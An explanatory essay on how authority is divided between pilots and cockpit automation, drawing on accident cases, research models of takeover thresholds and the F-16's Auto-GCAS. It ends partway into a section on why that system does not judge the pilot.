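# Who may take control: one-way and two-way authority between pilots and autonomous machines in aircraft

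## Authority, control and responsibility in the cockpit

Many aircraft now carry computers that can hold a course, refuse a dangerous command, pull away from the ground or land without help from anyone on board. A pilot can normally switch such a computer off or overpower it. Engineers, operators and regulators have to decide before the flight whether the computer may ever take control from the pilot, and whether the pilot may then take it back, because the pilot may be unconscious when the decision is needed.

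On 4 June 2023 a Cessna Citation business jet, N611VG, left Elizabethton, Tennessee, at 13:13 with one pilot and three passengers, bound for Long Island. At 13:25 the pilot read back a clearance to climb to 34,000 feet. Three minutes later a controller told him to stop at 33,000 feet because of crossing traffic, and he did not answer that call or any later one. The jet continued climbing to 34,000 feet, followed its filed route, passed over its destination at 14:32 and flew southwest for another fifty minutes before it spiralled into the ground in Virginia. All four people died. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the accident to a loss of cabin pressure, for reasons the investigators could not determine, on an aircraft that its pilot and owner had chosen to operate without supplemental oxygen. The autopilot probably flew the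 jet until it could no longer keep control.

For nearly two hours, a machine kept the aircraft flying steadily at an altitude where nobody on board could stay conscious without cabin pressure or an oxygen mask. The aircraft followed the planned route for the first hour, then flew away from the destination. A machine with more authority might have descended to breathable air, or landed. But somebody would have had to give it that authority in advance, along with rules for when to use it and what happens if the pilot regains consciousness at 10,000 feet and reaches for the controls.

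Discussions of who is in control of an aircraft are easily confused because "being in control" can mean several things. Control, in the narrow sense, is operating the flight controls, engines or systems at a given moment. Authority is the right, or the technical power, to decide who has control and to overrule the other party. Responsibility is being legally or morally answerable for the outcome of the flight. A captain who engages the autopilot in the cruise gives up control, but she keeps authority because she can disconnect it at any time, and she remains responsible if the aircraft goes off course. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats supervising automation as part of flying. Its guidance for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers managing automated systems and monitoring the flight as well as flying by hand.

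A captain can exercise her authority only while she is awake and paying attention. On N611VG, the autopilot had control and the man with the authority to redirect it could no longer do so. In newer designs, it is becoming common for one party to be authorised to do a task while another answers for the result. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues call this an "authority–responsibility mismatch" in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically. The party that answers for the result then has the extra job of watching the party that acts. Their example is a hover mode that engages automatically below a certain speed. The pilot may lose track of what the aircraft is doing and must keep checking the displays to be ready to step in.

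An autopilot guides an aircraft without direct help from the pilot. Early autopilots held a constant heading and altitude, while modern ones, according to SKYbrary's *Autopilot* (2022), can fly every phase from just after take-off to landing. The two-axis type in most light aircraft controls pitch and roll. According to the FAA training chapter *Automated Flight Control*, it can work alone or follow a course from the navigation system. In ordinary use, the pilot chooses the task and the autopilot carries it out.

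In older aircraft, cables, rods or hydraulics connect the stick to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which commands the motors or hydraulic actuators that move the surfaces. Every command therefore passes through software, even when the autopilot is off and the pilot is flying by hand. Designers can write that software to reduce or block a command, so the aircraft can limit what the pilot does without taking control.

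The US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines the pilot in command as the person with final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight. On an airliner this is normally the captain, even when the first officer has the controls. Pilots routinely hand control to each other without changing who is in command.

### Who may take control from whom

There are three possible arrangements. In the most familiar, only the pilot may take control from the machine, as with an ordinary autopilot. In the second, only the machine may take control from the pilot, who cannot take it back until the machine returns it. In the third, called two-way or bidirectional authority, each may take control from the other under written conditions. The first two are both called one-way or unidirectional, even though they put opposite parties in charge, so the term means little unless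 one also specifies who may take control.

Robotics researchers have a similar scheme, based on who can change how much the machine does by itself. In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) call it "adjustable autonomy" when only the human can, "adaptive autonomy" when only the machine can, and "mixed initiative" when both can. An adaptive machine can react faster than a person, but the operator cannot step in when it goes wrong. With adjustable autonomy the operator can always step in, but may do so too late or mistakenly. Tessier and Dehais think mixed initiative looks best in theory, if it is tuned properly. They also note that earlier work on human-machine teams had found ways to detect disagreements between the two but had not settled which should then prevail.

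Their own contribution is to grade authority over a particular resource, such as the steering of a vehicle. The weakest grade is access, which lets a party use the resource when it is free. Next is pre-emption, the power to take the resource from the other party whenever needed. The strongest is a control guarantee, which prevents the other party from taking the resource away once a party has it. Within any pair, more authority for one party means less for the other, so giving a machine a control guarantee removes the pilot's power of pre-emption. An ordinary autopilot has access, and its pilot has pre-emption.

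If the pilot and the machine both have only access to a resource, each must wait for the other to release it, which Tessier and Dehais call cooperation. If both have pre-emption, each can take the resource back indefinitely, which they call competition and describe as inefficient or even dangerous. Two-way authority with no further rules is competition in this sense. Stated conditions make it workable by settling when the machine may take over, when the pilot may take control back, and whose command counts if both act at once.

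An experiment at ISAE, the French aeronautical institute where Dehais works, shows how an operator and a robot can compete for control. Thirteen people each supervised a ground robot searching for targets. When the robot found one, the operator took manual control to identify it. At that moment the experimenter triggered a battery failure, which made the robot head back to base by itself. Three changes on the screen signalled this. Nine of the thirteen did not take them in, and kept trying to identify the target while the robot was trying to return to base. In a second trial, with eleven people, the software replaced the video the operator was staring at with a message about the battery for four seconds. Nine handed control back at once. The other two said they had understood the message but thought they still had time to finish.

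These operators controlled a slow vehicle remotely, with none of a pilot's training and far less at stake, so the proportions do not carry over to cockpits. The two who declined are still relevant because they were informed and awake, and disagreed with the machine. Resolving that kind of disagreement requires a rule about priority, not a better display.

In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA and San Jose State University call such rules "working agreements". These are packages of goals, procedures and divisions of responsibility that people draw up beforehand and that take effect quickly in flight. They are meant to help a pilot and a machine work together in the way that shared training on standard procedures lets airline crews who have never met fly together safely. The terms can be conditional. A machine might have authority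 to follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, and then have to ask the pilot before continuing. Shively and colleagues expect a human to remain pilot in command for the foreseeable future, but allow that a working agreement might let the machine take control in extreme cases.

### From a warning to a landing

A machine can be given several kinds of permission to intervene. The smallest is permission to warn, which leaves the pilot with control and all of the authority, including the freedom to ignore the warning. A machine that limits the pilot has more power because it can block part of a command, although the pilot is still flying. A soft limit resists the pilot's input but yields to enough force, while a hard limit cannot be exceeded in normal operation.

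A takeover gives the machine more authority, because it now issues commands of its own. Auto-GCAS, a system on some fighters, takes over briefly to fly a recovery away from the ground and then returns control. Garmin's autoland system can keep control for the rest of the flight. As Hirschman (2022) describes it in the magazine *Flight Training*, the system lands the aircraft at an airport it chooses if the pilot is incapacitated. A recovery of a few seconds needs little beyond the aircraft's position, its speed and a map of the terrain. A landing requires decisions about fuel, weather, runway length and other traffic, which otherwise belong to the pilot in command. It also takes much longer, so there is more time in which the pilot might wake up or might turn out never to have been incapacitated.

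Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked out what each step buys, using cars. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A computer must detect the danger and must also detect that the driver is not braking. It can then sound a warning or apply the brakes. If the two detections fail independently of each other, the chances of avoiding the crash are:

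- with a warning: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds to the warning)
- with automatic braking: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

The last factor in the first line cannot exceed one, so automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as a warning. With invented figures of 0.95 for each detection and 0.8 for the driver's response, the warning prevents about 72 per cent of these crashes and automatic braking about 90 per cent. If the driver or pilot is unconscious, the response factor is zero and the warning prevents no crashes.

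In the same model, a higher level of automation also makes each error more harmful without changing how often errors occur. When the road is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, a false detection of danger sets off the warning and the brakes equally often. A false warning is a nuisance, but false braking can get the car hit from behind.

The model also covers limits. Inagaki and Sheridan's second case is a driver who begins to change lanes in front of a faster car. A hard limit blocks the steering, while a soft limit stiffens the wheel and works only if the driver responds. The hard limit therefore prevents more crashes, but it also blocks safe lane changes that the computer wrongly judges unsafe. In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and other colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept the hard limit on steering, even though the simulated computer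 made no mistakes. Inagaki and Sheridan guess that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but resent one that stops them from doing what they are trying to do. They propose two-way authority, in which the machine can take over and the human can take control back. Whether pilots would react as these drivers did is an open question.

How much authority a machine is given also depends on the task. A proposed FAA safety framework classifies automation task by task, according to whether the automation can perform the task, whether the pilot must supervise it and whether the pilot could perform the task. One aircraft can therefore combine several arrangements. For example, a machine may have final authority over how steeply the aircraft may climb but none over where it goes.

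### What has gone wrong with the pilot

A machine can take control from a pilot who is able to fly and acting reasonably (a false takeover), or fail to take control when the pilot cannot or will not fly safely (a missed takeover). The likelihood of each error depends on the kind of pilot failure the machine must detect. Pilots may be unconscious, impaired, mistaken or malicious, and evidence of one condition may not be evidence of another.

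An unconscious pilot makes no inputs and does not respond to calls or prompts. Unconsciousness can take a long time to confirm from outside the aircraft, since radio silence may also mean a broken radio. The pilot of N611VG stopped answering at 13:28, but Air Force pilots did not draw alongside until about 15:20, when they saw a person slumped across the cockpit and got no reaction to radio calls, manoeuvres or flares. Equipment on board could prompt the pilot to press a button and detect within a minute whether the pilot had responded.

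An impaired pilot is harder to identify because he is still doing things. Hypoxia, or lack of oxygen, is the standard example. Between 30,000 and 35,000 feet, a pilot has roughly half a minute to two minutes to put on a mask and descend, and a sudden loss of pressure cuts that time by about half. The National Transportation Safety Board warned that a slow leak can be just as dangerous or worse, because the pilot's judgement fades before he notices anything. The symptoms include a false sense of well-being, so his own assurance that he is fine is poor evidence. Shively and colleagues suggest monitoring heart rate, blood pressure and gaze, and checking whether the pilot is doing tasks on time. These measures vary by degree, so somebody has to decide when a slow or confused pilot counts as incapacitated, meaning unable to perform the task.

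A mistaken pilot is healthy and well-intentioned but wrong. Engineers often use "dysfunctional" as a wider term for disoriented, fixated and ill-intentioned pilots as well as incapacitated ones. The evidence of a mistake is a mismatch between what the pilot is doing and what the situation requires, and Inagaki and Sheridan show that this can be either a missing action or a wrong one. The computer can detect a missing action by identifying a danger and checking whether the person has responded, but to detect a wrong action it must infer what the person is about to do and then check whether that is safe. Inferring intentions early is much less reliable than detecting a missing response, such as a failure to brake.

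A deeper difficulty is that a mismatch does not show who is wrong. The computer can't easily distinguish a pilot who pulls up because he has misread his instruments from one who pulls up because a faulty sensor has given the computer wrong data. An independent sign of the pilot's state would help. Tessier and Dehais looked for signs of attentional tunnelling, the narrowing of attention onto a single goal or display until alarms go unnoticed. They calculated a score from the operator's heart rate, how long he stared at one part of the screen and how many other parts he looked at. The score matched the experimenters' own judgement for the two people whose traces they published, one fixated and one not. This is a promising start, but it is very far from enough to justify taking control of an aircraft away from a pilot.

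Most of these signs fail when the pilot is malicious, because he is awake, his inputs are precise, and he can press a button on request. That leaves the flight itself as evidence. Shively and colleagues propose that a machine might act when a pilot has departed significantly from the flight plan "without a plausible explanation", first by contacting air traffic control or the airline and only in extreme cases by taking control. Somebody still has to judge the explanation, since pilots also leave the plan to avoid a thunderstorm or to get a sick passenger to the nearest runway.

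The rule for giving control back also does not work when the pilot is malicious. For other kinds of failure, letting the pilot retake the aircraft protects against a false takeover at little risk, although a designer would want to be sure that a body slumped on the stick did not count as a request. But a pilot who intends to crash would use the same power to defeat the system. To stop him, the machine needs a control guarantee, which would equally prevent an honest pilot wrongly classified as malicious from retaking control.

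## The arguments for and against letting machines take control

Debates about AI and human control usually concern how a person can stop a machine that is going wrong. William Lawless, a professor at Paine College in Georgia who studies teams of people and machines, thinks this leaves out half of the problem. Lawless (2024), in *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams*, objects that researchers discuss how AI affects people and how people can step in, for instance by approving what a drone does, but overlook the need for machines to step in when the person is dysfunctional. His examples are the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015 and an F-35 fighter that flew on for 60 miles after its pilot ejected in 2023. (The F-35 is an odd choice, because nobody was left in the cockpit to take control from.)

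In *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* (2020), Lawless had already proposed authorising machines to override dysfunctional operators of aircraft, trains and ships. He argues that human error causes most accidents and that the necessary technology already exists, in drones and rockets that land themselves. The point about human error is weaker than it looks, because accident statistics include the flights that people crashed but not those they saved after equipment failed. A machine with the power to overrule pilots would sometimes overrule pilots who were saving the flight.

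Lawless also holds that trust must be mutual. Pilots should rely on a machine only while it works properly, and the machine should rely on the pilot only while the pilot can fly. To do this, the machine would need to continuously estimate the pilot's fitness, and its permissions would change with that estimate.

He illustrates the lack of such a relationship with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, in which the car and its human operator were acting independently of each other. The details suggest a more specific fault, which is that the car had no authority to act on a danger it had detected. Its sensors detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, and its software determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. But Uber's engineers had disabled automatic emergency braking to make the ride smoother, accepting a higher risk of missed takeovers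 in exchange for fewer false ones. The car also did not alert the operator, who braked only after the collision.

Aviation engineers have argued about machine intervention for decades, and Auto-GCAS already takes control from the pilot to pull a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. The complaint that researchers overlook machine intervention therefore applies more to general debates about AI than to aviation.

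### Whether the entropy trade-off gives a rule

Lawless has a general theory of why some teams work better than others, and it would be useful if it could settle who should have authority. Its core is a trade-off:

ΔSEP × ΔMEP ≥ C

SEP, or structural entropy production, is roughly the energy a team wastes on holding itself together, for example through duplicated jobs or constant quarrels. MEP, or maximum entropy production, represents the team's productivity at its best. Lawless gives no value for the constant C, but if it were 12, a team with a SEP of 4 would have a MEP of at least 3, and cutting SEP to 2 would raise that minimum to 6.

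The formula is too strong if read literally, because it implies that a team that wasted almost nothing would be almost infinitely productive. In prose, Lawless claims only that such a team "has a chance" to put most of its energy into useful work.

Neither version yields a rule for which party should have control at a given moment, and Lawless does not derive one. To get such a rule from the formula, an engineer would need to measure SEP and MEP in the cockpit from second to second and compare their values with the pilot flying and with the machine flying. Even then, the formula describes the team as a unit. If the pilot and the autopilot push the controls in opposite directions, SEP is high whichever of them is right, and removing either one would lower it.

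The evidence for the theory also comes from organizations much larger than a flight crew. Lawless compared staffing across the world's largest oil producers and militaries, and treats surplus staff as redundancy that reduces performance. One supporting result, from Lawless in 2020, is a near-perfect statistical fit in a sample of five oil companies. Aviation mostly treats redundancy as protection, because a second pilot who seems surplus on most flights can take over if the first collapses.

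His work on group decisions comes closest to the question of authority. After studying public participation in the clean-up of radioactive waste, Lawless and others concluded that majority rule works better than requiring consensus, which lets a minority block everything. In an aircraft, an unconscious pilot would likewise block every takeover if control could change hands only by agreement. But majority rule would not solve the problem there, because a team of two has no majority when its members disagree.

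Lawless acknowledges that his theory is far from complete. Lawless and Moskowitz (2025), in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, wrote that extending it from human teams to human–machine teams presents "more questions than answers". Lawless, Brambilla and Russell (2026), in *Orchestrating Synthesized Human and AI-Agentic Workflows*, still listed as a research question what sensor information leads an F-16 to take control from its pilot. The engineers who built Auto-GCAS had to answer that question years ago, and they did so without using entropy. Lawless's case for machine takeovers does not need the entropy formula, only the premises that some pilots cannot fly safely, that a machine can detect this, and that the machine would then do better.

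### The 2019 wager

Lawless bet on his view in *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?* (2019), which appeared in a column of AI predictions that a referee could judge clearly when they came due. He bet that such a system would take control. Ranjeev Mittu, a branch head at the US Naval Research Laboratory, bet against him, and Donald Sofge, a roboticist at the same laboratory, was the referee.

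Lawless later said he had bet on a hunch, based partly on two-way trust, that human–machine teams were close to operating autonomously and might do so within five years. His account does not give Mittu's reasons. Evidence from self-driving cars at the time could have supported either man. Waymo's test cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles between driver interventions, while Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles.

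The five years ended in the autumn of 2024, and neither the magazine nor the participants appear to have published a settlement. The result would depend heavily on the wording. Lawless has also described the bet as being about whether people will authorise a machine to take control from a dysfunctional operator. On that reading, he had already won when he placed the bet, because Auto-GCAS was in service. But if the machine must authorise itself, as the title suggests, neither Auto-GCAS nor any other system approved in advance would count, because people gave it its authority.

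### Keeping the pilot in command

The classic case for leaving authority with the pilot comes from Charles Billings, a physician who studied cockpit automation at NASA and set out the principles of "human-centred automation" in the 1990s. He argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. To command it, they must be involved and informed, so they must be able to monitor the automation, and it must behave predictably. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, and each to have information about what the other intends to do.

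Two flights show why he cared so much about information. In 1985 a Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when its right outer engine failed. The autopilot kept the aircraft straight by lowering the left wing, but gave the pilots little sign of how much it was correcting, and they concentrated on the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. The captain regained control at 9,500 feet.

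In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse on a test flight. Its autopilot was preparing to level off at 2,000 feet, and had calculated the manoeuvre for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute with both engines running. The crew then reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure. The aircraft could now climb at only 2,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the original rate. The pilots could see that something was wrong but did not understand what the autopilot was doing. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was more than 31 degrees up and it was too late to recover.

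Both captains had full authority over the autopilot and exercised it, but they took control of aircraft whose condition they did not understand. Two-way authority would create more of these situations, because a machine that takes over from a pilot must usually hand control back.

Other accidents support giving the machine more authority. In July 2002 two airliners were on a collision course over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that could tell one crew to climb and the other to descend but could not fly the manoeuvres itself. One crew descended as instructed. The other crew's system told them to climb, but a controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The aircraft collided, although the TCAS instructions would have kept them apart if both crews had followed them.

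Pilots have also flown working airliners into the ground. According to one analysis of such accidents between 1987 and 1996, 30 per cent happened because the warning system failed to detect the terrain ahead, and another 38 per cent because the warning came late or the pilot responded poorly. Better terrain maps have helped with missing and late warnings, but they don't help when the pilot fails to respond.

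A pilot can remain in command even when machines act without the pilot's approval. During take-off, for example, the Boeing 777 automatically applies rudder when the thrust of its two engines differs by 10 per cent or more, which relieves the pilot of a chore. The harder cases are those in which the machine acts against the pilot's decision or makes a decision that the pilot would normally make.

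### Inagaki's model of an aborted take-off

Toshiyuki Inagaki, who worked with Sheridan on the comparison of warnings and automatic braking, accepts much of human-centred automation but questions whether the human must be in command at all times. Billings wanted machines to monitor the pilot, and Inagaki asks what a machine should do when it detects that the pilot is making a mistake.

His main example is an engine failure during take-off. Before each flight the crew work out a decision speed called V1, the highest speed at which they can start to brake and still stop on the runway. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off on the remaining engine and come back to land.

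In the model, a sensor gives an alert that an engine has failed, but the alert may be false. The pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates then either trusts the alert or assumes that the engine still works. Inagaki calculates the expected loss from three mistakes: taking off when the aircraft should have stopped, stopping unnecessarily, and braking so late that the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. He then compares an automated system with the two kinds of hesitating pilot for alerts that sound at different times.

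| When the alert sounds | Order of expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Well below V1 | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot ≤ machine | Pilot |
| Shortly before V1; a pilot who does not hesitate can still brake in time | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; the machine may be better or worse | Depends on the figures |
| Almost at V1; only the machine can brake in time | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; the machine may be better or worse | Depends on the figures |
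| Almost at V1; neither can brake in time | Machine ≤ distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot | Machine |

At low speed the pilot has time to think and may recognise a false alert, so human judgement is worth the delay. That advantage is gone by the last row, because when nobody can begin braking by V1, the right action is to continue the takeoff whether or not the engine has failed. A machine that follows this rule will always continue, but a pilot who believes the alert may brake and run off the runway.

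Inagaki found one way to keep the pilot in charge throughout. If the display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of only reporting an engine failure, the three expected losses in the last row become equal. This is a good argument for trying a better display before moving authority to the computer. However, when he and his colleagues tested the idea in a simulator of a twin-engine aircraft, the messages helped pilots decide correctly, but some still overran the runway. There were no overruns when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

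The pilot in this model is awake, healthy and trained, so Inagaki's argument goes further than Lawless's. It gives the machine authority over able pilots whenever acting quickly matters more than judgement. But it covers a much narrower situation, in which the choice is between two actions and people have agreed on the right answer before the aircraft moves. The machine must also have a correct V1, which depends on the weight, runway and weather data entered by the crew. Few decisions in flight are this well defined. A pilot deciding whether to give up on reaching his destination, for example, has no equivalent of V1 to go by.

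Automatic braking again did better than advice in Inagaki's driving simulations, this time with drivers whose attention faded while the automation was working well. In one of the designs that could brake by itself, the car tells the driver it is about to brake and then does so, without offering a veto. Inagaki added this level to the standard scale of automation for emergencies in which there is no time to consult the operator but acting without warning would startle them.

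He concludes that designers should stop insisting on permanent human command. People and machines both have limits, and authority should pass between them as the situation changes.

### Machines as subordinates

In 2025 Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, argued for treating machines as subordinates to whom pilots delegate work, rather than as partners with their own claim to command. Delegation keeps authority and responsibility together, as when a captain engages an ordinary autopilot.

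It also matches how people usually see AI, which is as a subordinate rather than a true teammate, according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human–AI teams. The review also found that giving AI more autonomy can help or harm, depending on how people and machines share control, how smoothly responsibility shifts between them, and whether the person still understands what is going on. This research covers many kinds of work besides flying, so it is only weak evidence about any particular cockpit.

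A subordinate can take control without becoming the commander's equal. Airlines train first officers to suspect incapacitation when the captain fails to respond properly to two calls, and to take over the aircraft if necessary. A pilot or an airline could likewise give a machine a standing order to land the aircraft if the pilot stops responding. The machine would then be following that instruction, and a pilot who woke up could cancel it.

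Delegation and two-way authority can therefore lead to the same design for an unconscious pilot, but they differ when the pilot is awake and disagrees with the machine. A subordinate machine may object, but it must give way if the pilot has heard the objection and still insists. Inagaki's machine would continue the take-off anyway, and Lawless's would have to resist the Germanwings co-pilot. A standing order can cover these cases only if the pilot gives up the right to cancel it, and it is hard to see how the machine would then still be a subordinate.

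### When a takeover is worth the risk

A simple calculation, in which all the figures are invented, illustrates what the two sides would need to agree on. Let q be the probability that the pilot cannot fly safely, M the loss from a missed takeover and F the loss from a false one. Assume for now that a takeover always works when the pilot needs it.

- If the machine leaves the pilot in control, the expected loss is q × M.
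- If it takes over, the expected loss is (1 − q) × F.

Taking over is better when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which rearranges to:

q > F / (F + M)

With M = 100 and F = 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. If an easy override lets an able pilot cancel a mistaken takeover at once, F might fall to 1 and the threshold to 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Even a low probability that something is wrong with the pilot can therefore justify a takeover, provided a mistaken one would do little harm.

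The last row of Inagaki's table is an extreme case of this. Continuing the take-off is right whether or not the pilot would have made a mistake, so a false takeover does almost no harm and the threshold is close to zero. Where a false takeover could crash the aircraft, F is as large as M and the threshold is 50 per cent.

If the machine takes control when q is only just above a threshold of 1 per cent, about 99 in every 100 such takeovers will be from pilots who were fine. That is tolerable if each one is only a brief nuisance. But F may grow with repetition, because pilots who keep losing control for no reason will start switching the system off, and it will then be off when a pilot does need it.

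The machine also needs a reasonable estimate of q. Because pilots are almost always able to fly, even a good monitor's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose that one pilot in 100,000 is incapacitated at the moment of checking, and that a monitor detects 95 per cent of incapacitated pilots and wrongly flags one able pilot in 1,000. Able pilots would then account for nearly all the alarms, and the probability that a flagged pilot is incapacitated would be only about 0.9 per cent, which is below both thresholds.

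The machine can get better evidence by asking the pilot to press a button. Suppose an incapacitated pilot never responds, and an able pilot whom the monitor has flagged fails to respond one time in 20. A failure to respond then raises the probability of incapacitation to about 16 per cent, at which the machine should take over under either threshold. Asking takes a few seconds, which a jet in the cruise can usually spare but a fighter diving at the ground may not have.

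Takeovers can also fail. If the machine saves the flight in a fraction s of the cases where the pilot needs help, the threshold becomes F / (F + sM). The threshold rises from 4.8 to about 9.1 per cent when F = 5, M = 100 and the machine succeeds half the time.

This version also shows the limits of the easy override. When the pilot is unconscious, the override lowers F without changing s, so it has almost no downside. But a malicious pilot can use the override too, so s is near zero and the threshold approaches 100 per cent. Removing the override raises s, but also raises F.

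## Fighters that pull up when the pilot is unconscious: Auto-GCAS

Since 2014, the US Air Force has let the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) take control of some of its F-16 fighters from their pilots to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. The system does not check whether the pilot is fit to fly. Such a check would often be too slow, because a hard turn can make a healthy pilot unconscious in about five seconds.

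### How a hard turn makes a pilot unconscious

In a 5 g turn, a pilot's body presses into the seat with five times its usual weight. The blood becomes heavier too, so it pools in the abdomen and legs, and the heart struggles to pump enough of it up to the brain. According to the review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, many people without protection cannot keep enough blood flowing to the brain above about 4 or 5 g. Their vision turns grey, then black, and then they pass out, which doctors call G-induced loss of consciousness, or G-LOC.

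Pilots wear a suit that inflates to squeeze the legs and abdomen, and they learn to tense their muscles while forcing their breath against a closed throat. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a fatal crash in 2018 credits the suit with an extra 2 to 2.5 g of tolerance and the straining with about 3 g. If these gains simply add to a pilot's natural tolerance, a well-protected pilot can withstand between 9 and 10.5 g. An F-16 can reach about 9 g, so a pilot who does the straining poorly has little margin.

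Greying vision can warn the pilot, but a fast pull may leave no time for it, because the brain's oxygen reserve lasts only four to six seconds. Among the 888 episodes analysed in *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve*, the fastest loss of consciousness took 5 seconds, and the averages for rapid pulls were between 9 and 10 seconds. G-LOC is fairly common. The review *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* lists surveys in which 14.8 per cent of 809 British fighter aircrew, 9 per cent of 65 Australian fighter pilots and 8.2 per cent of 594 Chinese aircrew reported having had it.

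The blackout lasts between 2 and 38 seconds. The pilot then regains consciousness but remains partly incapacitated for another 2 to 97 seconds. Most pilots would have time to recover in level flight at high altitude, but they may not in a dive.

The 2018 crash shows how little time there can be. A pilot in the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, flew upside down for 22 seconds during practice and then pulled into a descending half-loop. Flying upside down had sent blood towards his head, and his body had responded by slowing his heart and widening his blood vessels, which made him less able to tolerate the g-forces of the pull. He reached 8.56 g and passed out.

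At that moment the jet was roughly 3,500 feet above the desert and falling at about 640 feet per second. The F-16's dive recovery procedures set 2,300 feet as the minimum height for a safe recovery at that angle, and the jet would have passed it about two seconds later. The pilot began moving the controls again after five seconds, one second before he hit the ground. The safety officer's radio call to recover came at the moment of impact.

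In those two seconds, nobody could have established that the pilot was unconscious.

### What the computer calculates

Auto-GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout the flight. Descriptions by TWZ's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death*, by Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, and by the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version, give these steps:

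1. The computer reads the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, heading, bank angle and weight.
2. It retrieves the height of the surrounding ground from a map stored on board.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
4. It compares that path, with a safety margin, to the ground. If the path is clear, it does nothing and starts again.
5. If the path touches the ground profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
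6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

The third step makes the system tolerable in a fighter. A jet pointing at a mountain ten miles away is on course to hit it, but its pilot has plenty of time to turn. Auto-GCAS does not intervene at that point because the recovery path is still clear. It acts only when a recovery is about to become impossible. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the result as extremely agile manoeuvres made at the last second.

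The height at which this happens varies a great deal. A simplified formula for the height a jet loses while pulling out of a dive is:

height lost = (v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

Here v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration, n is the pull in multiples of g, and γ is the dive angle. The formula treats speed and pull as constant and leaves out the time the jet needs to roll upright. At 652 knots in a 50-degree dive, a 5 g pull uses about 3,200 feet of height. At half that speed it uses about 800, because the height is proportional to the square of the speed. A fixed trigger altitude would therefore be too low for some dives and needlessly high for others.

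A fighter has enough thrust to climb steeply from almost any position, so one manoeuvre is enough. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn tightly. The FAA VAIL Project describes a version for them that predicts a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It waits until the ground blocks all three, then flies the one that stayed clear longest.

Even during a takeover, Auto-GCAS does not control the whole aircraft. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) notes that the system cannot move the throttle. If a good recovery requires less power, the system still has to use the setting the pilot left.

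### The dive of 5 May 2016

On 5 May 2016 a foreign student pilot with the call sign Ocho was practising combat manoeuvres over the American Southwest, with his instructor in a second F-16. He rolled, pulled hard and passed out with the engine in full afterburner. After 22 seconds the nose was almost 50 degrees below the horizon and the jet was going supersonic. TWZ gives these figures for the dive:

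| Event | Altitude | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The student reaches about 8.3 g and passes out | Just over 17,000 ft | Not given |
| The instructor first calls "recover" | 12,320 ft | 587 knots |
| Auto-GCAS begins the recovery | 8,760 ft | 652 knots |
| The jet reaches its lowest point | About 4,370 ft | Not given |

The whole episode took just under 30 seconds. The Aviationist gives similar figures but a steeper dive, of 55 degrees.

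Ocho told Thuloweit that his vision usually narrows gradually under high g, but this time he had no warning. He remembered following the other aircraft with his eyes and then waking to the word "recover". He was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming and pulled back on the stick. Auto-GCAS had already begun to roll the jet upright, and his pull briefly took the jet above the standard 5 g.

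The jet cleared the ground by about 2,940 feet, according to its radar altimeter. The system acts at the last moment, but its safety margin probably accounted for part of that clearance, and Ocho's own pull must have added to it. The jet was losing about 840 feet every second when the recovery began, so a delay of three and a half seconds to check whether Ocho was awake would have used up all of the clearance and could have killed him.

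In two saves over Nevada in 2020, Auto-GCAS engaged much closer to the ground. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science, for *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, that the system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped, as Ocho had, but the Safety Center judged that they would have been too late on their own.

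### Why it does not need to judge the pilot

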